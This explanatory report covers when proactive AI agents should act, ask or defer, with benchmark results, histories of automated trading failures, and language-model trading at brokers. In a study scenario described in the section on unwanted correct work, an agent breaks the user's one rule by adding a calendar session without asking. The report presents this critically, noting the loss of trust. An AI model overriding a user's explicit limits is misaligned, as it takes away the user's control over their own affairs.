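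The threshold depends heavily on whether the user can undo the action. If the shop refunds the ink in full and returning it takes only $5 worth of the user's time, C falls to 5 and the threshold to 0.50.

Horvitz also considered a third option, asking the user. If reading and answering a question takes 50 cents' worth of the user's attention, asking in all ten cases above would still save $45 on the nine wanted orders and use $5 worth of attention, for a gain of $40 instead of a loss of $15. With these numbers, asking is better than buying without asking until the agent is more than 99% sure the user wants the order. Asking makes no sense for the reminder, because "Shall I remind you about your passport?" takes as much attention as the reminder itself.

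Duet's rules follow this pattern fairly closely. It reads and drafts without asking, since mistakes there do little harm, but asks before it pays or deletes. The ban on moving money between accounts is harder to explain, since a user who has approved a transfer presumably wants it. But if a mistaken transfer would lose $5,000 and a correct one saves $5 worth of effort, a transfer is worth making only if it is at least 99.9% likely to be correct. People who approve many requests a day may not read each one carefully enough to be that reliable. Anthropic may well have had other reasons for the ban, such as preventing fraud.

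The agent can do the arithmetic easily once it has the numbers, but it has to estimate all of them. Of these, researchers have mostly tried to measure the probability.

### Can a model tell when help is wanted?

*Proactive Agent* (2024), by Yaxi Lu and colleagues, was an early attempt with language models. They collected 6,790 events, partly from real computer use, and trained a model to propose help. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the model's F1 score as 66.47%. F1 combines precision, the share of an agent's interventions that were right, with recall, the share of chances to help that it caught.

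Tang and colleagues then recorded more than 500 hours of real work, mainly by students, taking a screenshot every second. This gave them 28,528 events, about a quarter of which involved an AI tool. They showed a model the previous five minutes of a person's activity and asked whether that person needed help now. The right answer was yes if the person had turned to an AI tool at that moment. For the cases where the right answer was no, they chose similar moments when the person had carried on alone, so that a model could not score well just by noticing that someone had left the desk.

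DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best accuracy from prompting alone, at 64.4%. The scores imply that about half of the test cases called for help, so random guessing would have been right about half the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 81% of the moments when people wanted help, and 61% of its interventions came at such a moment. Several other models recommended stepping in almost every time. One of them, Qwen3-VL-Plus, caught 97% of the right moments, but only 52% of its interventions were right. Its F1 score was 67.4%, about the same as an agent would have scored by always intervening.

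A precision of 61% is high enough for the passport reminder but far too low for the printer ink. Even for the reminder, whether an agent is precise enough depends on how often people need help. DeepSeek's model intervened at about half of the moments when nobody needed it. If people needed help at only one moment in ten, an agent with the same error rates would be right in about 15% of its interventions, which is below the reminder's threshold of 20%. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Tang and colleagues deliberately picked difficult cases, and most moments when nobody needs help are easier to recognize. But it shows why an agent that watches all day can be a nuisance even if it does quite well on a test where help is needed in half the cases.

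The models were even worse at guessing what kind of help the person wanted. None chose the right category, such as finding information or writing code, more than 39% of the time.

These figures may not reflect how well current assistants perform. The models tested are older and often smaller than the ones behind products such as Duet. The test also counts a moment as right if the person opened an AI tool, but someone who has just decided to ask a chatbot may not want another program to interrupt, and someone who never thought of asking might have been glad of the help.

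Models can improve with the right data. Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on only 741 examples from the recordings. Its accuracy rose from 57.3% to 74.0%, well above that of the best prompted model. Giving models an organized record of each user's habits also raised average accuracy, from 53.7% to 60.1%.

Bei and colleagues found that memory mostly helps an assistant miss fewer chances to help. They built a system that keeps a list of what the user intends to do and checks each new event against it. On the test from Lu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without any memory missed 88% of the chances to help, and two thirds of its interventions were unwanted. With the new system it missed only 6%, but 39% of its interventions were still unwanted, which is too many for an agent that spends money on its own.

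### Asking before the answer matters

Often an agent cannot tell what a user wants because it doesn't know the user's tastes. It could ask while the user is around and remember the answer for when the user is away. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do this. In its example, a user avoids crowded or loud events but never says so. The agent helps with a related task without asking about such events, and later accepts an invitation to a crowded one.

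The test had 20 simulated users with 284 hidden preferences between them. Each agent first had everyday sessions with a user, two for every hidden preference, and could ask any question. The user then went offline, and the agent made decisions that each depended on one of the preferences. Wu and colleagues scored only the agent's first relevant decision, because an absent user can't correct a mistake.

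The eight models tested made the right decision in only 15.0% to 23.7% of cases. When the researchers told them the relevant preference, the range rose to 82.5% to 96.7%. So when the agents failed, it was usually because they hadn't found out the preference.

When told they could ask about lasting preferences, six of the eight agents still almost never did. Wu and colleagues then instructed them to ask one question in every session. Seven did, but only 6% to 10% of their questions concerned a hidden preference. Neither approach closed more than 15.5% of the gap between knowing the preferences and not knowing them.

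The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only preferences that would change an agent's default choice, so the scores do not mean that agents get four out of five ordinary decisions wrong. It is also unclear how well anyone could do on the test. A newly hired human assistant would have trouble guessing which of a stranger's many habits will matter next month, and would annoy the stranger by asking about all of them. Wu and colleagues warn that an agent trained to ask more could become intrusive.

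It seems clear that an agent shouldn't treat a user's silence about a preference as evidence that the user has none. The agent could have left the invitation to the crowded event unanswered until the user came back.

### Working while the user is away

Hu and colleagues built ProAct, an agent that prepares for needs that may never arise. Between a user's messages, it predicts what the user will want next. It scores each prediction on how relevant it is to the user, how much the agent has yet to find out, how much the preparation would add and how timely it would be. It then researches only the predictions that score well. If the user has just scheduled a project review, for example, ProAct may collect the latest progress figures and a list of risks.

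ProAct can send the result at once, hold it for the next conversation or store it without telling the user. Storing it fits Horvitz's rule well. Unwanted notes in a file take none of the user's attention, so C is little more than the computing used, and storing results can still be worthwhile if the agent is wrong most of the time.

Hu and colleagues tested the system on 200 invented scenarios, in which a simulated user worked through a list of needs. The user took an average of 6.91 turns to finish, down 14.8% from 8.11, and unsupported claims fell by 28.1%. These gains are modest, given that the researchers designed the scenarios so that some needs followed predictably from earlier ones. The simulated user also skipped any need that the agent had already dealt with, whereas a person would have to read the extra material and decide whether to trust it.

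*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) introduces Proactivity-Gym, the most demanding of these tests. Its ten scenarios each cover seven to ten simulated days, with a clock, working tools and events that depend on what the agent has already done. In one, the agent works out a new flight booking overnight, gets the user's approval in the morning and then books it. Each scenario has three versions of the user, who differ in how much they let the agent do alone. Some opportunities are traps in which the problem has already gone away and the agent should do nothing.

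Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of nine models and three harnesses (OpenClaw, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex). They ran each combination three times on every version of every scenario, or 90 runs per combination. They scored the quality of the work separately from its timing, which was judged by whether the agent did urgent work first and put off competing tasks. They also recorded how often the agent went as far as the user wanted, whether that meant preparing something quietly, suggesting it or carrying it out.

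Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 65.1 out of 100 for the quality of its work. But it got the timing right only 51.7% of the time and went as far as the user wanted in 52.4% of cases. Every other model got the timing right less than 20% of the time and went as far as the user wanted in 39% to 51% of cases.

The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning for the main tests, which may have held them back. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for work quality rose from 50.0 to 58.9, but it got no better at judging how far to go. Quality and timing were only weakly correlated across runs (0.31), so a more capable model may do better work without much improvement in its timing.

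A model's judgment also depended on the harness, the software running it. Opus 5 scored 21.1% higher on timing in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, but was slightly worse in OpenClaw at going as far as the user wanted.

### How far can simulated users stand in for real ones?

Three of these tests depend on simulated users. A simulated week in Proactivity-Gym takes less than a week to run, and no real person is affected if an agent cancels the wrong flight. Simulation also lets researchers decide the right answer in advance. Wu and colleagues wrote the users' preferences themselves, so they could check by program whether an agent had respected them.

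Simulated users are much less convincing in the timing of their requests for help. Tang and colleagues took the moments when real people might have turned to an AI tool and had a language model decide at each one whether to do so. The real people made many requests close together, then paused for a long time. Tang and colleagues scored this pattern by comparing how much the gaps between requests varied with the average gap. Evenly spaced requests score −1 on this scale and randomly timed ones about 0. The real users scored 0.787 and the simulated ones 0.166.

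This difference affects how well an agent learns. Llama 3.1 8B reached 74.0% accuracy after training on real examples, but only 62.1% after training on the same number of synthetic ones. An agent trained on simulated users may learn to expect requests at a steady rate, and then interrupt a real user during an hour of concentrated work.

Models also seem to be poor judges of how much a person would trust an agent. In Proactivity-Gym, the judging models gave Opus 5 an average of 4.72 out of 5 for being understandable and 4.60 for seeming competent, although it often did too much or too little for the user. Their overall trust ratings mostly followed the quality of the work. Oh and colleagues also showed week-long records of an agent's behavior to 30 people, who cared much more about whether it had overstepped.

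A test with simulated users can show that an agent is able to follow a known preference, and failing it counts against the agent. Passing is weaker evidence that anyone would keep the agent switched on, because the simulated people in Wu and colleagues' test never change their minds, while real preferences can conflict or depend on the occasion. The human evidence is also limited, because the thirty participants read about a fictional week rather than living with the agent. Someone whose own calendar changed overnight might be angrier, or might not notice.

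### Correct work that nobody wanted

Some participants in that study read about a user who was taking a language class and had given an agent only one rule, which was to ask before adding anything to the calendar. On one day, the agent proposed a review session and waited for an answer. On another, it broke the rule by adding a session and a reminder without asking, then reported what it had done. The addition was useful, and the session was in a free slot.

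This is the best support for the objection that unrequested work burdens the user even when it is correct. The user has to stop to check it, and may wonder what else the agent has changed. In the study, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent stopped respecting the user's wishes, and rose by only 1.27 points when an agent resumed doing so. After one lapse and a return to good behavior, average trust was 3.43, compared with 4.43 at the start.

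Designers of these systems have responded mainly by changing when the work reaches the user. Oh and colleagues found that people accepted correct help in 26.7% of cases when it competed with what they were doing. They accepted help in 97.8% of cases when the agent worked while they were away, even though the result would need correcting in the morning. When immediate help would take only ten minutes to review and didn't interrupt anything, 64.4% still preferred to have it later. Duet's morning brief and ProAct's silent storage fit these findings.

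Deferred work still takes time to check. If an agent leaves 20 drafts overnight and each takes 30 seconds to check, the user starts the day with ten minutes of reading. That is well worth it if the user would otherwise have written all 20, but if they would have written only two, nine of those minutes go on messages that nobody needed.

Anthropic's other response is to let users approve actions and set how often Duet contacts them. This limits the damage an agent can do, but each approval request interrupts the user. The settings also work only if the agent obeys them, and the agent in the language-class example did not.

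Horvitz's rule can account for lost trust if the designer includes it in C. Suppose that one unnecessary reminder in 50 leads a user to switch off an assistant that would have been worth 200 over the following year, in the same units as before. Each unnecessary reminder then does 4 more units of harm on average, which raises C from 1 to 5 and the threshold for sending the passport reminder from 0.20 to 0.56. The agent should then send the reminder only if the user probably needs to renew the passport.

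## What software bought and sold by itself before language models?

Trading programs have bought and sold for decades. The firms that run them decide in advance which trades they want, whereas an assistant that reorders printer ink has to guess whether its owner wants any. In the 1980s, investment firms used computers to work out and send large batches of share orders. By the late 2000s, programs could place and cancel an order within thousandths of a second, without a person approving each one.

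### How a trading program works

An exchange keeps an order book, which lists the prices at which people and programs are offering to buy or sell something. It sends out a message whenever the book changes. A trading program takes these messages as its main input and applies a rule or a statistical model to them. One simple rule is to buy a share when its average price over the past ten days rises above its average over the past fifty. A statistical model might estimate how likely the price is to rise in the next few seconds, given how many buyers and sellers are waiting. If the result calls for a trade, the program produces an order that states the security, the quantity and usually the worst acceptable price.

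Before an order is sent, other code should check it against limits that people have set, such as the maximum size of a single order, the total holding and the loss in a day. This check replaces an approval step. If an order breaks a limit, it isn't sent, and the firm may shut down the whole program.

Trading programs differ in how much they decide. A market-making program offers to buy at one price and to sell at a slightly higher one. If it buys 1,000 shares at $49.99 and sells them at $50.01, it makes $20 before fees. If it has bought too many shares, it lowers both prices, which attracts buyers and puts off sellers until its holding shrinks. An execution program decides much less. A person has already chosen to sell, say, a million shares, and the program splits this "parent" order into many small "child" orders so that the sale doesn't push the price down too far.

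High-frequency trading has no precise legal definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014), but many people use the term for algorithmic trading that places orders within tiny fractions of a second. Market making is often high-frequency trading, while an execution program may run all day.

### How much trading is automated

In January 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, noted that estimates of high-frequency trading's share of volume varied widely but were typically half or more. The best official figure for futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now) is higher, but it covers all automated trading, not just high-frequency trading. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, proposed a rule on automated trading in late 2015. *Statement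 of Chairman Timothy Massad Regarding Proposed Rule on Automated Trading* put the automated share of trading over the previous few years at more than 70%.

Economists at the CFTC (2019) found that automated trading had continued to increase in all the major groups of futures. Another CFTC team (2019) studied 30 commodity futures contracts from 2013 to 2018 and found that the percentage of orders placed automatically had risen in every market.

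These percentages include trades placed by execution programs, even though a person chose what to sell, so an automated share of 70% does not mean that software made 70% of the investment decisions. The share also depends on whether one counts trades with a program on at least one side or only those with programs on both. If programs placed half of the buy orders and half of the sell orders, and orders were matched at random, the first count would give 75% of trades and the second 25%.

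### Kasbah's bargaining agents

Software could also trade for people who were not professional traders. *Kasbah*, a 1996 paper by Anthony Chavez and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, described a website where ordinary users created agents to buy and sell goods for them. Chavez and Maes originally wanted to reinvent the classified ad. A Kasbah selling agent contacted the agents of possible buyers and negotiated with them, rather than waiting for someone to read a listing.

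The seller gave the agent a desired price, a minimum price and a deadline. The agent started at the desired price and lowered it over time to reach the minimum on the last day. The seller also chose whether the decline was linear, quadratic or cubic. Suppose someone wants $200 for a bicycle but will take $120. After a fraction x of the time allowed, the asking price in dollars is 200 − 80x if the decline is linear, 200 − 80x² if it is quadratic and 200 − 80x³ if it is cubic.

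| Day | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| 2 | $184 | $197 | $199 |
| 5 | $160 | $180 | $190 |
| 8 | $136 | $149 | $159 |
| 10 | $120 | $120 | $120 |

Buying agents did the reverse, raising their offers over time. If a buyer's agent starts at $100 and rises in a straight line to $160 over the same ten days, its offer matches the linear seller's price after about seven days, at $143, and the cubic seller's after eight and a half days, at $151. The cubic seller gets $8 more but risks the buyer choosing another bicycle first.

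This is a very simple way to bargain. The agent couldn't tell whether $200 was a sensible price for the bicycle, and a buyer who understood the system would have known that the price would fall if they waited. But the seller could easily predict what the agent would do, which probably helps when the program doing the selling was written by a stranger. About two hundred people tried a slightly revised version in an experiment that October.

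Kasbah ran on what today's assistants would call a standing instruction with a spending limit. The seller set the goal and the limits, and didn't have to be present for the haggling.

### Shop prices and advertising

Software that changes prices became common among independent sellers on Amazon. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, quotes the Financial Times on programs that could keep a seller's price $1 below its rivals', or analyze data to find the price most likely to win a prominent place on the site. If two sellers of a $40 book both used the $1 rule, the price would fall to zero after 40 cuts, so each program needs a minimum price.

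Software also buys advertising space. When someone opens a web page, an exchange can auction the advertising space on it while the page loads. The exchange sends a description of the page, and often of the visitor, to bidding programs, which typically have about a tenth of a second to respond. If a program estimates a 0.2% chance that the visitor will click, and the advertiser values a click at $1.50, showing the advertisement is worth 0.3 cents to the advertiser. The visitor starts the auction, usually without knowing it. The advertiser's staff set a budget and a target beforehand and see only totals afterward.

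### The book that cost $23.7 million

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley tried to buy a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 textbook. Amazon had 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. Eisen recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that he first thought the prices of the new copies were a joke, but both sellers were large and well rated. The next day, both prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million.

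Eisen kept checking the page and worked out the two rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. The first rule makes sense because it keeps profnath's copy just barely the cheapest. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book. It had a better record with customers, so it could list a copy at a higher price and, if anyone ordered it, buy profnath's and send that on. The extra 27% would pay for the extra work.

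Either rule works well enough against a rival whose price stays put. Together they multiply the price in every round by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684,

which is an increase of about 27%. After n rounds, a starting price of $100 becomes $100 × 1.2684ⁿ. It doubles roughly every three rounds, passes $1,000 in the tenth and passes $23 million in the 52nd. At one round a day, that takes less than two months. The formula also fits the prices Eisen saw. He recorded bordeebook at $3,536,675.57 soon after he began watching, and eight more rounds bring that to the peak of $23,698,655.93, which the book reached on 18 April.

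Eisen points out that a spiral like this needs only two sellers whose multipliers have a product greater than 1. If both had used 0.9983, the product would have been about 0.9966 and the price would have fallen slowly. He also notes that neither program had a "sanity check". A maximum price of $200 would have stopped a spiral that started at $100 in its third round.

On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Eisen concluded that somebody had finally noticed. The cut alone did not fix the problem, because the same two pricing rules would have pushed the price back above $23 million in about 51 days. The high prices seem to have done no harm, mainly because a sale needed a human buyer and nobody would pay that much.

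### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, programs were on both sides of many trades, so there was no such protection. That afternoon US share prices fell 5% to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to the CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. Most of the detail below comes from the edited summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

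Investors were already worried about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of large US companies, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it sold all the contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of the same size, the company had used a mixture of manual orders and programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

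The program sold more when trading was heavy, as if heavy trading meant that many people wanted to buy. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next. If other firms then traded those contracts among themselves until volume reached 30,000, it would sell 2,700, even though no more investors wanted them than before. In Franklin and Graesser's terms, the program's actions affected what it would sense next, which on this occasion made things worse.

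High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts. They usually hold no more than three or four thousand, so they soon began selling too, mostly to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Offers to buy fell to less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped 1.7% in about 15 seconds.

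Another piece of software stopped the fall. At 2:45:28 the exchange's systems automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. In that time, selling pressure eased and buyers returned, and the price stabilized once trading resumed. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising fast.

Trading in individual shares had a separate crisis, made worse by firms' own precautions. Many market-making firms had built their programs to pause after an extreme price move so that staff could decide whether to go on. This is sensible for one firm, but when many pause at once, few buyers remain. Some traders took over by hand but could follow only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

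Orders to sell at whatever price was available were then matched with "stub quotes", offers at absurd prices that market makers post because they are required to keep quoting. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, though more than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. The exchanges and the industry's regulator canceled the trades at extreme prices that evening. Disputes over automated trades elsewhere have ended up in court.

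The fund's program may not have caused the crash alone. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with contributing to it. He had used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, which gave other traders a false picture of the market. In 2016, he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such fake orders. People still disagree about how much each program contributed, but the fund's 9% rule would have been dangerous in a falling market regardless.

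Regulators responded with a longer version of the five-second pause. Under a trial that began within weeks, a share whose price moved 10% in five minutes stopped trading across the United States for the next five minutes.

### Knight Capital's old code

In the flash crash, each program did what its owner had intended. But Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, ran a program by mistake that it had stopped using nine years before. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

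Knight's order router, SMARS, split parent orders into child orders and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had last used in 2003. Power Peg had a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped it from sending more child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

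In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the technician's work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

On the morning of 1 August, orders carrying the reused setting reached all eight servers. Seven handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because nothing was counting the results. From 212 small customer orders, SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold $3.15 billion of other shares it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million.

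Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails about an error labeled "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these as alerts and employees generally didn't read them. The account where the unwanted shares were piling up had a limit of $2 million, but it was not connected to anything that could stop an order. A separate monitoring program showed the growing positions but not the limits, so the person watching had to remember them.

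Senior staff saw the positions grow soon after the opening, and the firm's technicians tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made matters worse, because those servers then ran Power Peg as well.

Having people watch was therefore not enough, and for a while their intervention increased the losses. Knight had no check, just before orders left, that compared the shares going out with the shares customers had asked for. The SEC had required brokers to have controls against mistaken orders since 2011, and an earlier loss had given Knight another reason to review its own. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using test data after a weekend drill and produced automatic quotes from it when the market opened on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million and fixed only the system involved.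 After the later, larger loss, it agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Programs with few possible actions

All these programs acted on their own, most of them faster than a person could follow, but each could take only the few kinds of action its programmers had fixed in advance. SMARS could send orders, bordeebook's software could change a price, and a Kasbah agent could make or accept an offer. A program that learns from data can find better moments to buy or sell, but it still chooses among the same few kinds of order.

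None of these programs could handle a situation that its programmers had not foreseen. Any bookseller would have seen that a textbook with used copies at $35.54 was not worth $23 million, but neither seller's pricing rule took used copies into account. The 97 emails at Knight were in plain English, which SMARS could not read. Programmers can add a maximum price or a count of outgoing shares, but only once they have thought of the problem, which is often after the loss.

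A program limited to a few kinds of action can still lose a lot of money, as Knight found, because it can repeat one permitted action four million times. But it is easier to check, since every order has a price and a quantity that simple code can compare with a limit much faster than a person could read the order. A language model could have read Knight's emails and looked up the price of a used textbook, and people have since put language models in charge of trading accounts. A model that can also write to suppliers and negotiate refunds is much harder to check this way, because no number in an email shows whether sending it is a mistake.

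## Do language-model agents trade, and do they make money?

Language-model agents now trade shares, options and cryptocurrency with real money, and several brokers opened their systems to them in 2026. There is little evidence so far that they do better than someone who buys and holds an index fund, partly because the tests have been short, and a few weeks of results are a poor measure of skill.

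### What brokers let an agent do

Some brokers let customers connect an outside agent, which uses a model to decide what to do each time it runs. Others use a model to turn the customer's instruction into a fixed rule, which ordinary software then follows.

Robinhood, a US broker with about 29 million customers, began accepting outside agents in May. They connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI systems use other companies' services. The customer gives Robinhood's MCP address to a program such as Claude Code or ChatGPT, logs in and puts money into a separate account for the agent. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can read the balances, holdings and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts but can trade only in the separate one. It can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask.

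In September, Robinhood (2026) announced trading agents inside its own app. They ask the customer to approve each trade unless the customer turns this off. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, saw a demonstration in which the customer could choose between two OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and could limit the size of trades. Since Claude can place trades in Robinhood's app, Anthropic's ban on trading securities through Duet evidently applies only to that product.

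Public, another US broker, uses a language model mostly to write trading rules. A customer might ask it to buy a fixed amount of bitcoin whenever the price falls below its recent average. The model asks about anything unclear, then shows the customer confirmation screens to check. Public's *Agentic Brokerage Disclosure* warns that after this the company doesn't alert the customer before a trade or wait for an answer. Public says its agents make no independent decisions, according to FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios*, which makes them closer to automated scripts that a language model helped to write.

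Moomoo connects outside agents through a program on the customer's own computer, so the AI company never receives the login details. Practice trading with virtual money is the default. Customers can then choose between automatic trading and approving each order, according to the comparison *Best Agentic Trading Platforms for 2026* by Finder, a site that earns money from some of the brokers it covers.

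| Broker | How the agent connects | Limits on the agent | Approval of each trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, outside agent | MCP | The money in a separate account | Only if the customer wants it |
| Robinhood, agent in the app | Built in | The separate account and a maximum trade size | On by default |
| Public | Built in | The conditions and amounts the customer confirmed | None once the agent is active |
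| Moomoo | A program on the customer's computer | Rules set by the customer, with practice trading first | The customer chooses |
| Webull | MCP | Order size, order value and permitted securities | Always |

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched Coinbase for Agents in June. It lets ChatGPT and Claude trade and pay from a customer's account within limits the customer sets, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). The German broker Scalable Capital has opened its platform to AI assistants for analyzing portfolios and initiating trades, though the customer may still have to approve each trade. Finance Magnates' *Moomoo Joins the Agentic Investing Club, a Month Behind eToro* reports that the broker eToro gives each agent a sub-account with its own budget and risk limits.

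The two designs treat vague instructions differently. The News International gives the example of telling an agent to reduce exposure if volatility rises dramatically. At Public, the model has to turn "dramatically" into a condition that the customer can read before any money moves. An outside agent may interpret the word afresh on every run, so a 3% fall could count as dramatic on Monday but not on Tuesday.

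### From a standing instruction to an order

Colin Edsman, a hairstylist and stay-at-home father, has a team of Claude agents that run from a laptop at home, Hannah Erin Lang of the Wall Street Journal reports in an article republished by Hindustan Times. One, which he calls Alex, regularly scans the market for promising shares and funds. Another, Sarah, checks his open positions each day before trading closes, and a third, Elena, writes a weekly performance report. The agents trade in a separate Robinhood account.

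Suppose his standing instruction to Sarah is to sell any stock that has fallen more than 8% since he bought it, unless the fall looks temporary. At half past three, a timer on the laptop starts a run. The harness sends the model the stored instruction, and the model requests the account's positions and current prices from Robinhood. One stock, bought at $50 a share, is now at $45.50, down 9%. The model searches the news, finds that the company has lost its largest customer and predicts that the fall won't be temporary. It then requests the sale of all 20 shares.

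From here, fixed code handles the order. The harness checks whether the model may use the selling tool without asking permission. Robinhood's server checks that the login is valid, the order is for the agent's own account, and the account holds the shares. If Edsman has asked to approve trades, the order waits for him. Otherwise, Robinhood passes it to a trading firm or an exchange, and his phone shows a notification.

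This code would stop some mistakes but not others. If the model tried to sell 200 shares, Robinhood should refuse, because the account holds only 20. If the model confused two companies with similar names and sold the wrong one, the order would pass every check. The code also can't check whether a fall in price is temporary, and that judgment was the reason for using a language model. A programmer can add stricter checks. For example, the software documented in FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood* does everything in a live run except send the orders, unless the person who installed it changes the default.

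The team also depends on the laptop, so it can't check the positions if the laptop is asleep at half past three. Robinhood plans to solve this with Loops, which will run a standing instruction around the clock inside its app. At the end of October, Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* still listed Loops as coming soon.

### How much agents trade

By late September, more than 150,000 Robinhood customers, about 0.5% of the total, had opened accounts for agents. In early July there were about 70,000 such accounts, and The Information reported that customers were mostly experimenting, with some using the agents only for research.

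Robinhood also said that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts wrote that they were "transacting" that often, but a tool use can be as minor as looking up a price. Across 150,000 accounts, the average is about 200 uses per account per day. An agent that looked up a price every two minutes would use the tools 195 times in a normal trading day without buying anything.

Neil McDonald, Moomoo's US chief executive, estimated that agents could execute about 20% of the broker's trading volume by the end of 2026. He has a product to promote, and Moomoo doesn't seem to have published the share that agents actually execute. Its parent company's total trading volume in the third quarter was HK$5.01 trillion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Futu Holdings Q3 2026* (2026), but that includes orders people placed themselves.

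Agents could account for about 20% of trading volume even if only 2% of accounts had them, provided each of those accounts traded 12 times as much as an ordinary one. That share would also combine agents that choose what to buy with agents that only carry out a rule their owner wrote, as the official figures for automated futures trading do.

### What happened when researchers let models trade

The best-known test with real money is Alpha Arena, run by a small company called Nof1. In October 2025, Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures. The models all received the same instructions, prices and indicators, but no news, and they could borrow to enlarge their positions. A program queried them every few minutes for 17 days.

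Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 31%, Grok 4 lost 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 57% and GPT-5 lost 63%. Bitcoin ended the contest close to where it started, so buying and holding it would have beaten four of the six models.

Fees explain some of the losses. Nof1 found in early runs that models traded too often and that fees wiped out their small gains. At a fee of 0.045% of each trade, an account with $10,000 that opens a $100,000 position pays $45 to open it and another $45 to close it. After opening and closing 30 such positions, the account has lost $2,700 even if the price never moves. Some models also misread price lists that ran from newest to oldest, although the prompt stated the order.

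Nof1 held a second contest a few weeks later, in which eight models traded US shares under four sets of instructions. An experimental version of Grok was the only model to make money overall. Qwen3 Max, the winner in October, lost money.

Other tests have used simulated money.

| Test | What the models traded | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first contest | Cryptocurrency futures, 17 days in late 2025 | $10,000 each, real | Two of six models made money |
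| Alpha Arena, second contest | US shares, two weeks in late 2025 | $10,000 per account, real | One of eight models made money overall |
| StockBench | 20 large US companies, March to June 2025 | $100,000, simulated | The best model gained 2.5%, against 0.4% for buying and holding |
| LiveTradeBench | US shares and bets on Polymarket, 50 days in 2025 | Simulated, at live prices | A model's rank on a popular chatbot leaderboard did not predict its returns |
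| AI-Trader | US shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrency, late 2025 | Simulated | Most of the six models had poor returns and weak control of risk |

StockBench is the most favorable of these to the models. Several earned more than they would have by buying and holding the same 20 stocks, and most of the leading ones also had smaller losses at the worst point. But the best model beat buying and holding by $2,100 on $100,000 over four months, and GPT-5 gained only 0.3%. Simulations also tend to overstate a strategy's returns, because they usually assume every order goes through at the recorded price.

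All these models date from 2025. Today's models are considerably better at most other tasks and may also be better at trading, but LiveTradeBench is a reason not to assume so.

Some evidence suggests that language models can find useful information in the news. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023), Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang asked ChatGPT whether headlines published after its training data ended were good or bad for the companies they mentioned. Its answers helped to predict the next day's returns, especially for small companies and bad news. However, realistic costs took away much of the profit from trading on the answers every day, and profits shrank as more people used language models.

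### When the model already knows what happened

Lopez-Lira and Tang had to use later headlines because a model may have memorized the events in earlier ones. A model asked to trade as though it were January 2020 has already been trained on text about the pandemic, the crash in March and the recovery. It could gain from this without recalling any prices. In a test on data from 2023, a vague association between Nvidia and success would have been enough to make a large profit.

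Telling the model to ignore what it learned in training doesn't reliably help, because that information still affects which companies and arguments it selects. Researchers can hide company names, but a model may still identify a firm from its products or accounts. The safest test uses events that happened after the training data ends.

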